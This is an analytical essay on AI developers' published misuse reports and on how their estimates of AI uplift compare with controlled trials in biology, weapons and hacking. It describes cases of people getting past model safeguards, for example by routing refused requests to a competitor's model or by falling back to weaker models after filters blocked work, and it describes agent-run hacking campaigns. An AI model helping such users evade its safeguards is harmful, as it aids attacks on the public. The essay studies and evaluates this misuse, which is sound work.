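Outsiders have confirmed parts of several cases, sometimes unintentionally. The best example is probably OpenAI's October 2025 case on Chinese-speaking hackers, which overlapped with phishing groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. OpenAI had the prompts, while Volexity saw the attacks from the victims' side. According to The Stack, Volexity concluded with high confidence that the group it calls UTA0388 was using language models, because the group ran so many varied campaigns so quickly and made nonsensical decisions that a person probably wouldn't make. This is unusually good evidence because Volexity had its own grounds for thinking that a model was involved.

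Most corroboration covers the operation but not the AI's role in it. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described an attack on guests using hotel Wi-Fi, which it named CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used this method. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks happened, but not that Claude helped run them.

Developers can sometimes compare a model's output with what was published. Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text exactly. Anyone can read the post, but only Anthropic can show where the text came from. Much of the evidence on the International Burke Institute is also public. Readers can compare its articles with the originals, and the scholars it falsely listed as experts can say they never joined.

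Older reporting can also help outsiders check a case. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product sold by a company called S2T, using a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. Three years later Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform with very similar functions, and linked it to the same company. Anthropic's findings can't have influenced the brochure, which came first. The brochure also described later stages, such as breaking into people's devices, which Anthropic could not confirm.

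Despite their faults, these reports give outsiders something to test, which most AI developers don't provide. Google has published accounts of the misuse of its Gemini models since January 2025, but few other developers have a comparable series. ChatGPT and Claude may therefore appear in the most published cases because their misuse is the best documented, rather than because criminals and spies prefer them.

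The dating-app studio used several companies' models. Claude held the conversations, another model suggested replies for the paid human workers to send, and a third produced profile pictures. Anthropic informed the other companies but didn't name them publicly. It also disclosed that Moonshot, a Chinese competitor that develops the Kimi models, had been passing customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Anthropic said it believes one of those customers was affiliated with the Chinese military and was engaged in surveillance.

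### Whether the law requires disclosure

California and the European Union both require some AI developers to report serious incidents, but neither designed the requirement for this kind of misuse.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The term covers certain thefts of a model, losses of control and deception by a model, as well as actual harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of the ways the act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful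 human oversight.

No case in either company's reports clearly meets that test. The known damage from GTG-1002 was too small, and the case would probably also fail because people approved each stage of the attack. Ordinary propaganda and romance scams are outside the definition. A developer that had discovered GTG-1002 and told nobody would probably not have breached this duty.

The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last category is the most likely to cover cases like these. The strongest candidate is GTG-50029, the hacktivist who stole records of Europeans'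 political opinions and made people searchable by name, because EU law gives such data special protection. The Act covers an "incident or malfunctioning", so a developer may have to report a case even if its model didn't malfunction and only followed a hacker's instructions. The Malian interception platform and the Bangui radio station are much less likely to qualify, because they mainly affected people outside the EU.

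Even where developers have a duty to report, they report to a regulator and not to the public. California exempts these reports from its public-records law and plans to release only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

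## How the reports' estimates of AI's contribution compare with controlled trials

Jacob Klein said GTG-1002 would have needed about ten people without Claude. This is an estimate of uplift based on Klein's judgement of what the hackers could have done alone. A controlled trial instead measures how a comparison group performs without AI.

In a trial, uplift is a difference between two success rates:

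uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Researchers also report the ratio of the two success rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of 100 people finish a task with a model and 4 of 100 finish it without one. The difference is 8 percentage points and the ratio is 3. The ratio alone can mislead, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% also gives a ratio of 3. Some papers instead give an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. In the first example, that is 12/88 divided by 4/96, or about 3.3.

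In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and judges it by speed, scale and depth. This is broader than a success rate. If a scammer who would have succeeded anyway now needs a day instead of a month, a trial that counted only successes would not measure the gain in speed. But investigators can't observe what the hacktivist who broke into 14 European targets would have done without AI, so they have to estimate it from the person's apparent skills, how long such work normally takes, and what they believe the model can do.

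"Without AI" can also mean either without any model or just without Claude. The control groups in Anthropic's own trials have the internet but no model, because the company considers the internet the most accessible alternative. But in 2026 someone who loses access to Claude can often switch to another model. The covert platform for virologists did this automatically, sending a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. AI may therefore have helped the platform's customers a lot even if Claude added little.

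### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience in a fully equipped lab for eight weeks. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet for help. The rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Together, the tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus.

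Only 4 of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). That is a difference of −1.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

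Other results slightly favour the models. People with models grew cells successfully more often (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the procedures. In a pooled analysis that the researchers had not planned, people with models were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So these models probably gave novices some help in the lab but are unlikely to have tripled their chances of success. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

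*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered biology questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline result is that novices became "4.16×" more accurate, but the interval it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is smaller but still large, at about 3.4.

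Both trials used mostly the same generation of models, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the AI. One trial tested answers to hard virology questions, while the other tested lab work such as keeping cells alive.

One exception in the computer study matters for the threat reports. On a long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and people without models did about as well (0.58) as people with them (0.53). The test had some technical problems, but the researchers plausibly explain the result by saying that the models had mainly been helping people find the right source, which a practising virologist usually knows already.

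### Anthropic's trials with biologists

OpenAI ran an early trial with biology experts and students in January 2024 and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic has since run several trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

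The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a harder trial. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recreating a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used an older model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic says the Mythos group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet.

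Even the best protocol had two critical failures, so nobody in any group wrote one that would work, and uplift measured by success rate was zero. The biologists with Mythos Preview came closer to a working protocol, which matters if they or a colleague could have fixed the remaining errors.

Groups this small also give noisy averages. In an earlier round, ten people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor. The extra day they had to fit in their 16 hours, four days rather than three, could explain the difference, but so could chance, easily.

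Anthropic calls a second exercise in the same document an uplift trial, but mentions no control group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and experts then judged how much the model had helped. Threat reports estimate AI's contribution in the same way, but with less access to the user and the finished work.

More recent models don't always get a trial. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5 because it judged the model no more dangerous than Mythos 5. For the later Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. But it objects that this conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, with no sign that outsiders checked it.

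### The five biology cases

The biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve working scientists. Anthropic doesn't accuse them of intending harm, and it withholds their countries and institutions. One case involves the platform for virologists. In the others, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, a customer of an account reseller wrote a grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, and two researchers worked on venoms and toxins.

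The scientists' intent was unclear because the same work can protect people or harm them. Knowing how bird flu adapts could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. The grant application proposed to weaken a virus. The venom researcher wanted new painkillers, but the collection also included compounds that paralyse. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports, which looks suspicious but might also protect unpublished work. Even a sincere answer from the scientists might not settle what the work was for. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive science.

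The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic estimates that Claude provided "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Anthropic's filters had blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic considers incapable of expert-level biology. Anthropic examined the exchanges in detail and found the help consistent with those limits.

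"Clerical" does not accurately describe designing a study. The estimate also relies on Anthropic's prior beliefs about the two models, so it isn't fully independent evidence of how much they can help. It is convenient for the company because it implies that the filters worked. Still, the number of messages doesn't refute the estimate. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

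The grant application is a very different case. The customer had Opus 5 draft all of it in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics, which is far faster than writing it by hand. But the application described a laboratory equipped for dangerous viruses, and scientists who work in such a place can presumably write their own. Claude may have saved them weeks without changing whether the research happens.

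Anthropic rightly argues that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but not that anyone would use it to develop a weapon. The cases help by showing that virologists go to a lot of trouble to get access to Claude. They don't show how much difference the model makes. The trouble people take suggests that they find it useful, but this is weak evidence of its effect because people misjudge how much models help. As the laboratory trial went on, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that models were helping.

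### Weapons tests without a human user

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published the same day as its September report, tested how well models do weapons and intelligence work alone in simulations. In one test, a model wrote software to steer a drone into a vehicle and revised it after each of 12 flights. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. Across all nine versions of the test, including moving and camouflaged vehicles, Opus 5 hit the vehicle on 20% of launches, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did so on 1.6%.

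Other tests involved finding people. Mythos Preview guessed where photographs had been taken with a median error of 37 km, compared with 151 km for the best human players of a location-guessing game, although the images were different.

Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't measure uplift directly here, but calls the results a floor because a motivated person would also have the internet and real test flights. That seems right for the engineers in its weapons cases, who already had expertise and hardware, but doubtful for novices. In the computer study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the model's own score may be closer to a ceiling for a beginner. Even the biologists in the Mythos Preview trial added little to the model's performance, averaging 4.3 critical failures compared with 4.0 for the model working alone.

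The tests also don't show how good the software in the cases was. Anthropic released Opus 5, the best performer on the drone tests, in late July 2026, about two months after the Russian drone team began work.

### Which way the differences bias the estimates

The controlled trials differ in several ways from the cases in the threat reports. The last column of the table below gives the likely error in applying a trial's result to the people in those reports.

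| | Trials | Published cases | Error from applying the trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Novices, or biologists new to weapons work | Mostly people already working in the field | Unclear |
| Models | Mid-2025 models in both novice trials | Often newer ones | Too low |
| Safeguards | Off in the laboratory trial and Anthropic's trials | On, though people evade them | Too high |
| Task | One defined task, with any equipment supplied | A whole project, including money and materials | Too high |
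| Outcome | Tasks finished or quality of a plan | Also speed and number of victims | Too low |

There are exceptions. The bird flu researcher used much weaker models than Mythos Preview, so the trial of Mythos Preview would overstate the help the researcher got. Safeguards were on in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Anthropic's filters also let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because they are mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

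The difference in users is the hardest to judge. Experts may benefit more from a model because novices often can't tell when it is wrong. But experts also need it less, as the virology task with the supplied paper suggests. A laboratory trial with experienced biologists would most closely match Anthropic's five cases, but nobody appears to have published one.

The reports' estimates have their own biases. Developers publish their most notable cases, which probably makes AI's contribution look larger than it is for the typical misuser. Crediting the model with everything it produced also inflates its contribution, because the person could have done some of that work without it. If the person also used other companies' models, investigators who look only at their own company's logs miss that work, which makes AI's contribution look smaller.

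### Hacking, where a trial is missing

Anthropic's boldest claims about uplift concern hacking, the area where the trials are least helpful. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a Meta study of 62 employees, half of them security experts. Each spent an hour on a hacking exercise with a search engine, then an hour on a different exercise with both a search engine and a Meta model. Meta reported no statistically significant uplift. Everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have distorted the comparison. Results from a 2024 chatbot are also weak evidence about the agents that hackers use now.

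No controlled trial of hacking with the agents of 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The closest study is *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a mainly qualitative study of 41 people who used an AI assistant in a live hacking contest. The researchers also entered autonomous agents, which beat most of the human teams and came second overall. That fits Anthropic's claim that AI has closed much of the gap between individuals and well-resourced teams, but the performance of agents working alone in a contest doesn't show how much they add to a criminal's results.

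Anthropic's example of uplift in hacking is GTG-50014, a group of criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion. In one break-in, the group went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

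That may well be true, but Anthropic gives no timings from before the criminals had AI. Security firms and past victims of ShinyHunters presumably have some. Comparing those with the 2026 break-ins would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the criminals' targets and experience will also have changed, but it would replace some of the guesswork about how long the break-ins would have taken without AI.
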